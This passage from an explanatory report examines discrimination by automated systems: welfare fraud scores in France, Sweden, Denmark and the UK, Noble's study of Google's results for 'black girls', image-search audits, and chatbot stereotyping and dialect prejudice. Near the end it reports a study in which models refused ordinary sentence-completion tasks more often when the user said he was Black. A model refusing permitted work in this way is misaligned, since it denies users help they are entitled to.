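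The second argument is about whether the "decision" is the score or the later choice to investigate. CNAF points out that inspectors had not checked 37 percent of households in the highest score band, 0.9 to 1, within a year. The organisations answer that the chance of a check rose steadily with the score, from 28 percent in the 0.6 to 0.7 band to 63 percent in the highest. They rely on a 2023 ruling in which the European Union's Court of Justice treated the calculation of a credit score by SCHUFA, a German credit agency, as a decision. The 37 percent figure shows that inspectors have some freedom, but CNAF's own minutes suggest they have used very little of it for the top 1 percent.

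France's Defender of Rights, an independent official who handles discrimination complaints, submitted an opinion in October 2025 concluding that CNAF had not shown that its extra checks on protected groups were necessary, and had not disproved indirect discrimination. The judges still have to decide whether CNAF can justify the disparity, so La Quadrature du Net goes too far when it presents the opinion, on EDRi's website, as confirmation of serious discrimination.

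The organisations expected a hearing in spring 2026, and the court does not appear to have ruled yet on whether the score is lawful. CNAF replaced the formula during the case, so the organisations have also asked the court to rule on the new version if it rejects their challenge to the old one.

### Sweden, Denmark and the United Kingdom

Sweden's social insurance agency used a machine-learning model to choose which parents to investigate when they claimed a benefit for staying at home with a sick child. In 2024 journalists at Lighthouse Reports and *Svenska Dagbladet* analysed 2017 data on about 6,000 people, which a government inspectorate had collected. They found that the model wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without degrees more often than others. The data showed which claims contained mistakes, so the journalists could measure the disparity,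 which is stronger evidence than a list of suspicious inputs. But the sample was small and already several years old, and the agency denied that its system discriminated.

The Danish evidence is weaker. The authority that pays most Danish benefits has used dozens of models to look for fraud. One estimates whether someone who claims as a single person really lives with a partner, and another looks for ties to foreign countries. Amnesty International, which investigated the models in 2024, warned that they could penalise migrants and people in unusual living arrangements. For example, a model that treats the typical Danish household as normal may flag an extended family sharing a flat. Amnesty had good reason to suspect a disparity but could not measure one, because the authority did not provide the data needed to compare outcomes between groups.

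British officials have measured disparities in at least one system. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used a machine-learning model to find suspicious requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit for people of working age. An internal assessment, which campaigners obtained in 2024, found significant differences in outcomes by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department defended the system partly by saying that an employee always made the final decision about a payment. That helps protect against a wrongful refusal, but it doesn't prevent a delay or an unnecessary investigation.

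The department has since released little evidence on whether such gaps persist. In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many referrals were correct, and how the results differed between protected groups. In its answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the DWP said that it does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and it gave no figures for any group. In November it told MPs about a limited live test for choosing claims to review. The two statements are compatible, because a review can come before an investigation or take place without one. The distinction may matter less to a claimant who has to send in bank statements to keep her benefit.

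### How common is the harm?

These examples became public because something had gone wrong, or because somebody suspected it had. Journalists and lawyers have little reason to investigate a welfare office whose software corrects payments accurately. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) describes harmful practices in nine countries, including Australia, France, the Netherlands and Sweden, and argues for a ban on risk profiling in social security. The report shows that similar failures happen under very different governments. It cannot show what share of automated systems fail, because Amnesty did not start from a complete list or a random sample.

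The selection may also hide some kinds of harm. A person who receives a false debt notice knows about it and may still have the payslips to disprove it. A single mother who passes three inspections in five years has no obvious error to report, and she can't know that her married neighbours weren't inspected. Robodebt affected hundreds of thousands of people and still took more than three years to reach a decisive court hearing, so a smaller disparity in inspections could easily last longer.

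Amnesty also says that there is very little published evidence that risk profiling works. This is a good reason to demand evaluations, but it doesn't prove that the systems are harmful. A few governments have begun to produce the necessary data. Amsterdam piloted its own score, Smart Check, and then dropped it. CNAF has promised to compare its new score with random selection and with checking the households that receive the most money, and to record which groups its inspectors visit.

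## What did Noble show about Google's results for Black women and girls?

Search results leave no lasting record, unlike a welfare agency's letter demanding a false debt, which the claimant can keep and show to a court. The same search may return something different next month, so Noble had to save pages as she found them. Her most detailed evidence is a screenshot from 18 September 2011 of Google's results for "black girls".

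### The searches for "black girls"

Noble first searched for the phrase in 2009, after a friend, André Brock of the University of Michigan, suggested it. She tried it again while looking for things her stepdaughter and other young relatives might enjoy. Her book dates this second search to autumn 2010 in the introduction and to spring 2011 in the first chapter. Both searches returned pornography, although she had read a lot of Black feminist work on her laptop and expected this history to affect the results.

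In *Google Search* (2013), Noble analysed the results page from September 2011. Five of the first ten unpaid results sexualised Black girls, through pornography or otherwise, and the top one was a porn site. Three were blogs about the social or cultural lives of Black women and girls. Another belonged to Black Girls, a British rock band of white men. All the advertisements beside the results were pornographic or highly sexual. In The Root's *Google Equates Black Girls With Sex; Why?*, Noble added that only one result came from an organisation that supports Black girls (Black Girls Rock!) and that none was about President Obama's daughters.

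The results changed over the years in which she kept checking:

| When | What "black girls" returned |
|---|---|
| 2010 | A porn site came first |
| September 2011 | Another porn site came first, and half of the first ten results were sexual |
| End of 2012 | The first result was a site that played on stereotypes of Black women but was not pornographic |
| 2017 | Far fewer results were pornographic than in 2011 |

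Noble's students got similar results. Noble (2012), in *What Search Engines Say About Women*, describes a classroom exercise in which a volunteer typed the phrase into Google in front of the others. Porn sites topped the results in two different years. The students suspected a mistake, so they tried quotation marks and made sure nobody had logged in to Gmail. The exercise is useful evidence that Noble's own search history had not produced the results. But the students were all in the same part of the Midwest, and she warned that their location might have affected what they saw.

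### Other groups and suggested searches

Noble's 2012 article also reported that searches for "Latinas" and "Asian women" brought up pornography, dating sites and fetishes. A search for "Black women" returned pages about "angry black women" and articles on why Black women were less attractive. The word "girls", which pornographers often use for adult women, may therefore explain part of the 2011 result, but it can't explain all of it, because the search for "Asian women" returned pornography without that word.

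To show that race made a difference, Noble needed to compare these results with those for white girls, and her evidence on this is less clear. The publisher's description of her book calls the results for "white girls" radically different, but in an extract published by Time, she includes white girls among the groups whom Google's results sexualised, commercialised or treated as curiosities in 2013. She wrote in The Root that sexist content was consistently worse for Black, Latina and Asian women, but gave no figures. Her 2013 article counted results only for "black girls", so it cannot show how much of the problem was due to race and how much to the way the web depicts girls and women generally. If, for example, five of the first ten results for "black girls" and four of the first ten for "white girls" were sexual, race would account for the smaller part.

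Noble also saved autocomplete suggestions, the endings that Google offers while someone is typing. In January 2013 she recorded what Google suggested after "why are black women so". The suggestions on the book's cover include "angry", "loud", "lazy" and "annoying", along with "attractive" and "confident".

Later that year, an advertising agency made posters for the United Nations using real Google search suggestions. The suggested endings for "women should" included "stay at home" and "be slaves". The campaign presented these as evidence of what people believed. Noble objected that this blamed users and ignored the company that had built the search engine.

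Autocomplete depends heavily on users. A Google spokesperson told NPR that the popularity and freshness of search terms were among the factors behind its predictions. The company also said it tried to block offensive terms, and that in June 2016 it had changed the system to avoid completing people's names with disparaging words. The suggestions therefore reflected both what users typed and what Google chose to leave out. They could also make someone think of a question they had not meant to ask.

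### Images of teenagers and hairstyles

In June 2016 Kabir Ali, a Black high-school student in Virginia, posted a video of two Google image searches. "Three black teenagers" returned police mugshots, while "three white teenagers" returned wholesome pictures of smiling young people. The video spread widely within two days. According to Time, Google described the results as an anomaly beyond its control. One of Ali's followers later found that the search for white teenagers included a picture suggesting criminality, and that the search for Black teenagers returned more wholesome pictures than before.

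In the same year, people shared image results for "unprofessional hairstyles for work", which mostly showed Black women with natural hair. Noble uses both examples to argue that Google presents whiteness as normal and respectable.

The results may have a less direct explanation, because image search relies partly on the words around a picture. If news sites publish more mugshots of Black teenagers, and photo agencies label more of their cheerful stock pictures "white teenagers", the search engine will reproduce the difference. An article criticising employers who call natural hair unprofessional could also supply a picture for the hairstyle search. Someone would have to trace each image to its source page to find out how far this explains the results. Even if it explained all of them, a person who saw only the pictures would miss the criticism.

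### Dylann Roof's search

Noble's most serious example is Dylann Roof, a white supremacist who killed nine Black worshippers at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, in June 2015. He had written in a manifesto that news of the Trayvon Martin case, in which a neighbourhood-watch volunteer shot dead a Black teenager, prompted him to type "black on White crime" into Google. The first site he reached belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group, and had page after page about white people murdered by Black people. "I have never been the same since that day", he wrote, as quoted in Pacific Standard's *Dylann Roof's Fateful Google Search*.

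Noble argues that Google led Roof to propaganda when he needed accurate information about crime. Most murder victims in the United States are killed by someone of their own race, so the idea of a hidden wave of attacks on white people was false. The Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors hate groups, makes a stronger claim in *Dylann Roof murdered nine people because of a lie about 'black-on-white crime'* (2018). It attributes his immersion in such propaganda at least partly to the way Google's algorithm can shape "fragile minds".

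We should be careful with this claim because the account comes from Roof himself, who had an interest in presenting his hatred as the result of discovering facts. Nobody can know what he would have done if the first result had been a table of official crime statistics. Pacific Standard also warns against claiming to identify a single moment when someone became radical.

His account is better evidence of a weakness in ranking. Racist groups used the phrase "black on white crime" far more than criminologists did. A search for those words will therefore find many pages written by racists, and even a good ranking method may put one at the top.

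### Why pornography came first

Noble begins her explanation with how Google ranked pages by links and other signals, including clicks. By 2013 Google was indexing more than 30 trillion pages and using over 200 factors to rank them, according to company figures she cites. Google could not tell from these signals whether the person searching was a twelve-year-old girl or a man looking for pornography. The rock band appeared on the first page, which shows that the meaning of the phrase counted for little in the ranking.

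Businesses then competed for the phrase through search engine optimisation. A site could repeat "black girls" in its text and code, and arrange for other sites to link to it with those words. Pornographers had the money and motive to do this well. People without much money sometimes managed it too, as when critics of George W. Bush created so many links that a search for "miserable failure" led to him. But most community groups could not keep up such an effort. Black Girls Rock! did rise high on the first page in one of Noble's classroom searches, but it was running a national campaign for a television special at the time.

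Google also sold advertising beside the results. Through AdWords, advertisers chose keywords, set a daily budget and paid for each click. Anyone could buy "black girls" as a keyword, and Google did not ban explicit advertisements from AdWords until 2014. Noble concluded in The Root that identity was "for sale to the highest bidder".

Finally, Google could make money whichever site came first. It sold advertisements on the results page and, through its AdSense programme, placed them on other companies' sites. Google did not necessarily lose money if a porn site outranked a charity for Black girls, so it had little financial reason to intervene.

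The weakest part of this explanation is the link between advertising and the unpaid results. In her book, Noble writes that the advertising algorithm influences results that don't appear to be advertisements. She had earlier written in The Root that Google used separate algorithms to place advertisements and rank pages. Her screenshots show pornographic advertisements next to pornographic results, but they don't show that buying the advertisements produced those results.

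The later changes also suggest that advertising was not the only cause. Google removed most of the pornography from the search for "black girls" and still earned its money from advertising, so its business model did not require those results. In the book's introduction, Noble allows for either wilful neglect or a profit motive, but her evidence better supports neglect. Advertising may help explain why Google took so long to act, since the results did it little harm until people complained.

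### Did the results simply reflect demand?

Noble argues that if the results did mirror what most people were looking for, that was itself the problem. Even if every Black girl in the country searched for herself, people looking for pornography would still outnumber them. A small group therefore cannot determine the results for its own name when many more people search that name for something else.

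Suppose 10,000 people type "black girls" in one day, and 8,000 of them want pornography. If Google ranks pages by clicks, porn sites will fill the top of the page, which seems to suit the 8,000. They could easily add "porn" to their search, though, and Noble says she has no objection to their getting what they ask for. The other 2,000 have no equally obvious word to add, because "black girls" already describes what they are looking for. Putting ordinary pages first would delay the majority by a few seconds and spare the minority a page of pornography.

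This argument is strong, and it holds even if Google measured demand perfectly. It shows that popularity is a poor rule for ranking results for a phrase that names a group of people, many of them children. It does not prove that Google favoured pornography over what users wanted.

Google offered a filter for sexual content, and Noble acknowledges that results varied with whether people had turned it on. A careful parent could have used it to avoid some of the pages Noble found. But Google chose the default setting, and a child searching alone was unlikely to change it. The filter also did not screen out a site that insulted Black women without showing pornography.

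### What a few saved pages can prove

Noble did not sample searches, so her saved pages do not show how often Google's results were racist or sexist. Many searches about Black women may have returned nothing objectionable. Results also varied with time, place and the user's settings.

Noble answers that she was interpreting particular results, which did not require a sample. This is reasonable if her claim is that Google gave pornography a prominent place in a search for "black girls". She has a dated screenshot, she and her students got similar results over several years, and Google later changed the results. She also cites a 2011 study by Martin Feuz, Matthew Fuller and Felix Stalder to support her view that personalisation changed results less than most people believed. Many other people therefore very likely saw much the same page.

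Noble's evidence does not show how many people saw the results or how the results affected them. She cites a 2012 Pew Research Center survey in which 73 percent of search users said that most or all of the information they found was accurate, but this general trust does not show that users would take a porn site as a truthful account of Black girls. Later researchers have used audits to measure how common stereotyped results are and experiments to test whether those results change users' views.

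The same limits apply to her broader claim that such results are fundamental to how the web operates. She supports it with new examples that kept appearing in the news after Google corrected the old ones. But with billions of searches a day, some offensive results would probably appear even if they were becoming much rarer. To show that the problem persisted at the same rate, she would have needed to repeat a fixed set of searches every year.

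### Google's corrections and its responsibility

Google changed the results for "black girls" in 2012, although Noble gives two dates. In a note dated 15 April in *Missed Connections*, Noble (2012) reported that pornography was no longer the main result and wrote "Thanks, Google". Her book dates the change to August and says that results for Latina and Asian women remained pornographic. She later told readers of *Time* that she could not say whether her article had influenced the company.

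The change caused some confusion when the book came out in 2018, because the publisher's description still presented the old results as current. Alexander Magoun, a historian at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, criticised the book after a search did not return the results in the description. He then admitted that he had not read the book, and apologised. Noble explains in the book that Google had changed the results.

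Google usually defended its results by saying that its software produced them automatically. In 2004 the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights organisation, complained that a search for "Jew" returned antisemitic and Holocaust-denial sites. Google replied that its technology was neutral and that the results depended on how people used the word. It advised users to search for "Jewish people" instead. The league said it was pleased with the reply, but Noble found that the search still returned some antisemitic sites in 2012.

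When an offensive picture of Michelle Obama appeared in image results in 2009, Google first posted a notice about offensive results. After protests from the White House, it moved the picture lower in the results. Noble thinks Google undermines its defence when it denies control over its results and then corrects them. When a reporter asked her about the search for Black teenagers, she replied, "If Google isn't responsible for its algorithm, then who is?"

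Noble is right that Google is responsible for rankings it has the power to change. But Google could not check in advance what every possible search would return, so a bad result does not prove that anyone at the company knew about it or wanted it. Google's responsibility became much greater once someone reported the problem.

Google seems to have known at least a year before Noble saved her screenshot that searches for the names of some groups led to pornography. In 2010 it introduced Google Instant, which showed results as people typed. According to Noble, the feature at first left out the words "Latinas", "lesbian" and "bisexual" because their first pages of results were pornographic. The blogger Veronica Arreola asked at the time why Google could not move the pornography to the second page instead.

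### "Technological redlining" and a public search engine

Noble calls the wider problem "technological redlining". In the original redlining, American lenders denied mortgages to people in Black neighbourhoods, which government maps had marked in red. Noble extends the term to digital decisions that profile people by race and reinforce their unequal position, including the price of a loan and the results of a search.

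The comparison with redlining fits some of Noble's cases better than others. Redlining was an allocative harm because it denied people homes, whereas the harm from the results for "black girls" was mainly representational. A study by Latanya Sweeney of Harvard, which Noble describes in The Root, provides a closer parallel. Sweeney found that searches for names more common among Black people were more likely to bring up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who saw one might wrongly suspect an applicant of having a criminal record.

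Noble's closest example is Kandis, a Black hairdresser in a college town, whom she interviewed for the book. Kandis said the review site Yelp had made her business harder to find. She had also lost customers because the local university was admitting fewer Black students after dropping affirmative action. The interview shows how an online ranking can threaten someone's livelihood, but not how much of Kandis's lost income was due to Yelp.

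Noble wants the government to regulate Google and break it up. She also told The Scholarly Kitchen (2018) that it was disingenuous to expect advertising companies to behave like public information services. She thinks taxpayers should instead fund public-interest alternatives for people to use alongside commercial search engines. This is in some tension with her demand that Google take responsibility for its results, but a government could reasonably regulate Google and fund alternatives, as many already regulate commercial broadcasters and fund public ones.

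Public funding would free a search engine from the need to please advertisers, but it would not solve the problem of how to rank pages. Pornographers would still publish more pages than charities for Black girls, and would still try to reach the top of the results. A public engine that ranked pages by links and clicks could return much the same results as Google did in 2011. To do better, it would need librarians or other editors to choose reliable sources for searches about groups of people. Someone would have to appoint these editors and protect them from politicians who wanted to hide criticism. Noble shows in her account of library catalogues that professional classifiers can also misrepresent minorities.

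Cost is another difficulty, since a rival to Google would have to index trillions of pages and then persuade people to use it. A smaller service for schools and libraries would be more realistic, because it could cover far fewer sites and still help a girl who wanted to read about people like herself.

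## Do search engines and chatbots still stereotype, and does it matter?

Noble saved results for a few searches she had chosen, so she could not say how often stereotyped results appeared or whether they changed anyone's mind. Other researchers have run thousands of searches from fixed lists and used experiments to test how the results affect people. More recently, they have applied similar methods to chatbots.

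### Advertisements for arrest records

Latanya Sweeney had no arrest record, but a Google search for her name brought up an advertisement suggesting that she might have one. In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) tested whether such advertisements appeared more often in searches for people with names common among Black Americans. She took 63 first names given mainly to Black or mainly to white babies, found real people with those names, and searched for 2,184 full names on Google and on the Reuters website, which carried Google's advertisements.

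On one site, 81 to 86 percent of searches for names such as DeShawn and Jermaine brought up an advertisement suggesting an arrest, compared with 23 to 29 percent for names such as Jill and Emma. The overall gap was much smaller, with a Black-identified name 25 percent more likely to bring up such an advertisement on the site with more advertising.

The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sells public records. Its advertisements often suggested an arrest when it had no record of one. The company told Sweeney that it had given Google the same wording for groups of last names, regardless of first name. If so, Google's software may have learned which wording got more clicks for each name. Neither company would then have intended the disparity, but the software would have put Black job applicants at a disadvantage by responding to users' prejudices. Sweeney did not measure whether employers saw the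 advertisements or acted on them.

### Google's keyword tool

Google removed most of the pornography from its results for "black girls" in 2012, but its Keyword Planner, which suggests search terms that advertisers might want to buy, continued to link the phrase with pornography until 2020. When The Markup (2020) entered "Black girls", the tool returned 435 suggestions. Google's filter labelled 203 of them as adult, and many of the rest would also have led to pornography. Most suggestions for Latina and Asian girls, and for boys of all three groups, were pornographic too. "White girls" and "White boys" returned no suggestions.

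Google blocked all such combinations soon after The Markup asked about them. It said a filter had failed but did not explain the empty lists for white children. LaToya Shambo, who runs a digital marketing firm, told The Markup that pornographers had published more material about "Black girls" than anyone else had. That could explain the suggestions for Black girls but not the empty lists for white girls, because pornographers use the phrase "white girls" too. If Google had deliberately blocked the combinations with "white", it knew how to fix the problem and had done so only for white people.

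### Who appears in image results

In 2015 Matthew Kay and colleagues compared Google's image results for 45 occupations with official figures on who did those jobs. *Fairness in Image Search* (2023) gives some of their figures, including those for authors and chief executives in the table below. The results generally exaggerated existing gender imbalances, according to *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI* (2021). *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) reports similar results for 96 occupations.

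Danaë Metaxa and colleagues repeated the comparison with 2020 data and found little improvement. They also measured race and found that in an occupation where 22 percent of workers were people of colour, only about 16 percent of the people pictured were.

In the largest study, *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues collected the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 categories of people, such as "nurse" and "neighbour". They collected the images in August 2020 and paid 6,392 people to label the faces. They could match 685 of the categories to official employment figures.

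| Occupation | Women among workers | Women in Google's pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 56% | 25% |
| Chief executives | 27% | 11% |
| A job in which half the workers are women (Metaxa) | 50% | 42% |
| Average of 685 occupations (Guilbeault) | 46% | 42.5% |

The best-known examples are therefore much worse than the average. Google's pictures amplified the imbalance by showing fewer women than actually did the jobs, but in a typical occupation the difference was a few percentage points. News articles showed no overall lean towards men in the same occupations. A photograph of a doctor usually reveals the doctor's sex, which a sentence can leave out.

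The size of the bias also depends on what the results are compared with. *Finding the white male* (2024) reports that men outnumbered women in image results for national legislatures. Since men also outnumber women in most legislatures, a search engine that matched reality exactly would also show more men. An audit can show how far the images differ from reality, but not whether a search engine should match it.

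Researchers have measured race much less often than gender. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) summarises research which found that general image searches for people mostly returned pictures of people with light skin. None of these studies repeated Noble's search for Black girls on a large scale, so we know more about how Google depicts female chief executives than about how it depicts the group that prompted her research.

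### Do the pictures change what people think?

According to *Representativeness and face-ism*, Kay and colleagues found that image results shifted people's estimates of how many women worked in an occupation by about 7 percent. They tested only short-term effects.

Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, looked at hiring. They first searched Google Images for "person" in the main language of each of 52 countries. Men made up about 90 percent of the people in the results for Hungary and Turkey, and about half for Iceland and Finland. The share of men tended to be higher in countries with more gender inequality, which accounted for about a quarter of the variation between countries.

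They then showed 130 Americans image results for four jobs that few people have heard of, including "peruker", or wig-maker. The pictures were nine-tenths men for some jobs and half men for others. Participants thought a woman was more likely than a man to do the job 31 percent of the time after seeing mostly men, compared with 58 percent after seeing equal numbers. When choosing between a male and a female applicant, they chose the woman about 24 percentage points more often after seeing the balanced pictures.

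These effects are large, but the experiment made large effects likely. Participants knew almost nothing about perukers, so the pictures were nearly all the evidence they had, whereas a manager hiring an accountant has met accountants before. Participants also made their choices immediately, and nobody was actually hired.

In an experiment with more familiar jobs, part of their 2024 study, Guilbeault and colleagues asked 423 Americans to look up occupations in Google Images or Google News, or to search for unrelated things such as apples. Participants then rated how strongly they associated each job with women or men, from −1 for women to 1 for men. Ratings in the image group were on average 0.06 further from neutral than in either of the other groups. That difference is small, but the ratings for some jobs differed much more. The rating for "model" was −0.32 after reading text and −0.62 after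 looking at pictures.

Three days later, the researchers gave participants a second implicit association test, which measures how quickly someone pairs women with the arts and men with science. Only the image group still showed significantly more bias than the people who had searched for unrelated things. Psychologists disagree about how reliable this test is, and the researchers call the result suggestive. The three-day follow-up is the longest in any of these experiments.

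Pictures may also distort ideas about age. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found that women looked younger than men in pictures from Google, Wikipedia and other sites, although there is no such age gap in the American workforce. In an experiment with 459 people, those who found a picture of a woman doing a job guessed that its workers were, on average, 1.75 years younger than a control group did, while those who found a picture of a man guessed 0.64 years older than the control group. But participants chose their own pictures, so those who already imagined the workers as young may have been more likely to pick a woman.

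These experiments show that image results can change beliefs, which Noble had argued without testing. The changes were usually small when people already knew the job. Vlasceanu and Amodio suggest that the effects of repeated searches could add up, but the effect of one search could also fade before the next. The experiments didn't follow participants for long enough to find out.

### What chatbots write about people

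Many people now ask a chatbot questions they would once have typed into Google. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. Chatbots run on language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Much of that text comes from the same web that Google searches.

Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, collected 500,000 short texts from five models in 2023. Their prompts described ordinary situations, such as a star student helping a struggling one, without mentioning anyone's race. They used the characters' first names as a proxy for race and found that minority characters were far more likely to be in the weaker position. In an extreme example from their 2025 summary, Anthropic's Claude made "Juan" the struggling student 1,380 times and the star once. The pattern is clear, but the exact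 ratio means little, because two more stars called Juan would have reduced it from 1,380 to 460.

Those models are long out of date. For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) collected about 650,000 stories in ten languages from 23 newer ones, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4. Each prompt specified one fact about the main character, such as religion or income, and a situation, such as a job interview. Software recorded what else the model made up about the character.

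The researchers looked for traits that were at least twice as common among characters of one kind as among all characters. If 5 percent of all characters worked in finance but 12 percent of Jewish characters did, the association would count. They then asked 247 people in Britain which associations reinforced harmful stereotypes. Each of the 23 models produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations, along with around 200 harmless ones. Twelve models linked Jewish characters with finance, and three linked women with administrative jobs. More capable models did no better. Telling a model to avoid stereotypes helped, but asking it for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

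Claude Opus nevertheless scores 99.7 percent on BBQ, a standard multiple-choice test of bias. The two results are compatible because there is nothing wrong with a single story about a Jewish banker. The stereotype is visible only across thousands of stories, so a company that checks answers one at a time will miss it.

Such patterns could also affect decisions about real people. In their 2025 study, Guilbeault and colleagues had a version of ChatGPT write 34,560 résumés for applicants with male or female names. It made the women on average 1.6 years younger than the men, with 0.9 years less experience. When asked to score résumés out of 100, ChatGPT rated older men highest. The effect was small, with each extra year of age adding only about 0.04 points more to a man's score than to a woman's. Young women scored higher than young men.

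### Judging people by their dialect

African American English is a dialect with its own consistent grammar, in which someone might say "I be so happy" to mean that they are usually happy. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave language models tweets in this dialect and in standard American English, without mentioning race. They then measured how likely each model was to describe the writer with words such as "lazy" or "intelligent". In simplified form, the comparison is:

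association = log P(word | dialect) − log P(word | standard English)

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2 percent after the dialect version and 1 percent after the standard one, the result is log 2, or about 0.69. A positive number means the dialect made the word more likely. Some of the tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, so only the dialect could explain a difference between the two.

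The models, which ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, linked African American English to stereotypes more negative than any recorded about Black people in American surveys, including surveys from the 1930s. They also matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models returned a guilty verdict 68.7 percent of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in standard English. For defendants already guilty of murder, they returned a death sentence 27.7 percent of the time for African American English and 22.8 percent for standard English. These figures show that dialect alone could change a model's decision, but they do not predict real sentences, because no court decides cases this way.

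Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the models were biased against unusual English in general by trying other dialects, including Appalachian English, and text with errors. Such a bias could not adequately explain the results.

Newer models still stereotype. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When he rewrote a text in African American English, the models were on average 77 percentage points less likely to call its tone professional and 31 points less likely to call the writer hireable. All 19 models judged the African American English version less favorably on both questions.

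The 77-point gap is partly due to the question's wording, since many people take "professional" to mean formal, standard English. The 18-point fall in how often the models called the writer intelligent is harder to excuse, because the two versions had the same content. But the dialect test used only 35 pairs of texts, and Törnberg had inserted the dialect's features, so ordinary writing might produce smaller gaps.

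Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tried to separate the effect of race from that of a dialect's prestige. They gave ten models 260 sentences in four kinds of English and asked about the writer as a tenant, a neighbour and a roommate. All ten linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with worse qualities than standard American English. Educated Nigerian English fared better than standard American English when the writer was considered as a tenant, but worse when considered as a roommate. So the models seem to respond to a dialect's status as well as its speakers' race. An AI model wrote the Nigerian sentences, though two native speakers checked them.

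These studies measured models' output in tests. Companies already sell software that uses language models to screen job applicants and tenants, but none of the studies measured how many real applicants had been turned down for a job or a flat because of their dialect.

### Why the slurs went but the associations stayed

When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 used only positive words. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this contrast to how companies train their models. A model first learns from web pages, which contain both open racism and mockery of Black speech. Developers filter out many pages with slurs, but a page that makes dialect speakers look stupid may contain no word a filter would catch.

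Filters can also remove African American English from training data. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, cite research in which the dialect made up 0.007 to 0.18 percent of the documents in major training datasets. Such datasets contain few ordinary examples of the dialect that could offset the mockery.

Companies then train the model with human feedback. People compare its answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. A reviewer can easily reject an insult about Black people, but to notice dialect prejudice, they would need to compare answers to the same request written in two dialects. The usual training data contain no such pairs. The model therefore learns not to insult Black people, but its associations with how some of them speak stay the same.

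Hofmann and colleagues tested this by comparing GPT-3, which had no such training, with its successor GPT-3.5, which did. On a scale from −2 to 2, the score for the words the models used when asked about African Americans improved from 0.22 to 1.05. The score for the words they associated with the dialect barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could be due to chance. The two models may have differed in other ways, but the results fit the explanation well.

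Human feedback may even make things worse. Companies often use a second model, trained on reviewers' choices, to score answers automatically. Haq and Saldías cite a study in which such models tended to prefer standard English to African American English.

### Where bias has fallen or reversed

Some kinds of bias seem to have disappeared. Early language models recommended different pain treatment depending on a patient's race and sex, and some 2023 models repeated false medical beliefs about race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found no such disparity when current models assessed pain. But the task was short, and the authors warn that the same families of models still show bias in other tasks, including recruitment.

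Other tests of chatbots on ordinary tasks have also been reassuring. *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* found that letters for men and women applying to train as orthopaedic surgeons were similar in length and overall style and differed only subtly in word choice. When researchers asked three chatbots in late 2024 to invent instructors for medical simulation courses, about half were women, according to *AI and inclusion in simulation education and leadership*.

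In hiring, the bias has partly reversed. Törnberg also gave the models short biographies that differed only in the person's name. All 19 were more likely to rate someone as hireable if the name was Black or Arab than if it was white, on average by 3 percentage points for Black names and 8 for Arab names. Human employers did the opposite in a well-known American experiment that Sweeney describes, where applicants with white names got 50 percent more interview calls than applicants with Black names and equivalent résumés.

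Törnberg suspects that companies trained their models specifically to avoid this well-known form of discrimination. If so, they overcorrected on one question and neglected others, since the models were still 6 points less likely to call people with Black names self-disciplined. An auditor who checked only names and hiring would conclude that the models favoured Black applicants, and would miss the large disadvantage for those who wrote in dialect.

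Safety training can also make chatbots less helpful to users who mention their race. Haq and Saldías asked two models to complete sentences from Wikipedia on subjects such as politics and religion. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black. When the instruction was in African American English instead, they almost never refused, but their answers were more negative in tone. The dialect appeared in only one short instruction, which the researchers had drafted with AI help, so real speakers might get different results.

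Google now also places AI-written answers above many of its search results, but there appears to be no audit of these answers on the scale of these chatbot studies. Tests of chatbots alone cannot replace such an audit, because the answers also depend on which web pages Google finds. They could therefore combine a model's stereotypes with the ranking problems that Noble described.

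## How does scale enlarge the harm?

A few search engines and chatbots answer questions for more than a billion people, and one state's software can decide every welfare claim in that state. Scale can make a fault in such a system more harmful in at least five ways. A single mistaken rule can affect everyone whose case the software handles. Several organisations can use the same system and so reject the same people. Government databases can hold far more about poor families than about rich ones. A system's decisions can create the data it uses for later decisions. Other agencies can reuse information that people gave only to get help.

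The evidence is much better for some of these mechanisms than for others. Mistaken rules have harmed hundreds of thousands of welfare claimants, and American officials have opened welfare records to new uses. Allegheny County holds more data on families who use public services, but nobody has measured how far this raises their scores above those of equally safe families. Researchers have observed shared failures in hiring and in commercial AI products, though not in welfare. They have studied feedback loops mostly in models.

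### One error applied to everyone

In a hypothetical state, 400 caseworkers each decide 250 claims a year, and one of them mistakenly counts student loans as income. If 4 percent of claimants have such a loan, that caseworker will wrongly refuse about 10 people a year. If a programmer puts the same error into software that decides all 100,000 claims, the state will wrongly refuse about 4,000.

All 4,000 people the software refuses have student loans, whereas the same number of mistakes spread among the other 399 caseworkers would affect many different kinds of people. An error on this scale can disadvantage a whole group even if the overall error rate stays the same. Robodebt did this to Australians with irregular work by averaging their annual income.

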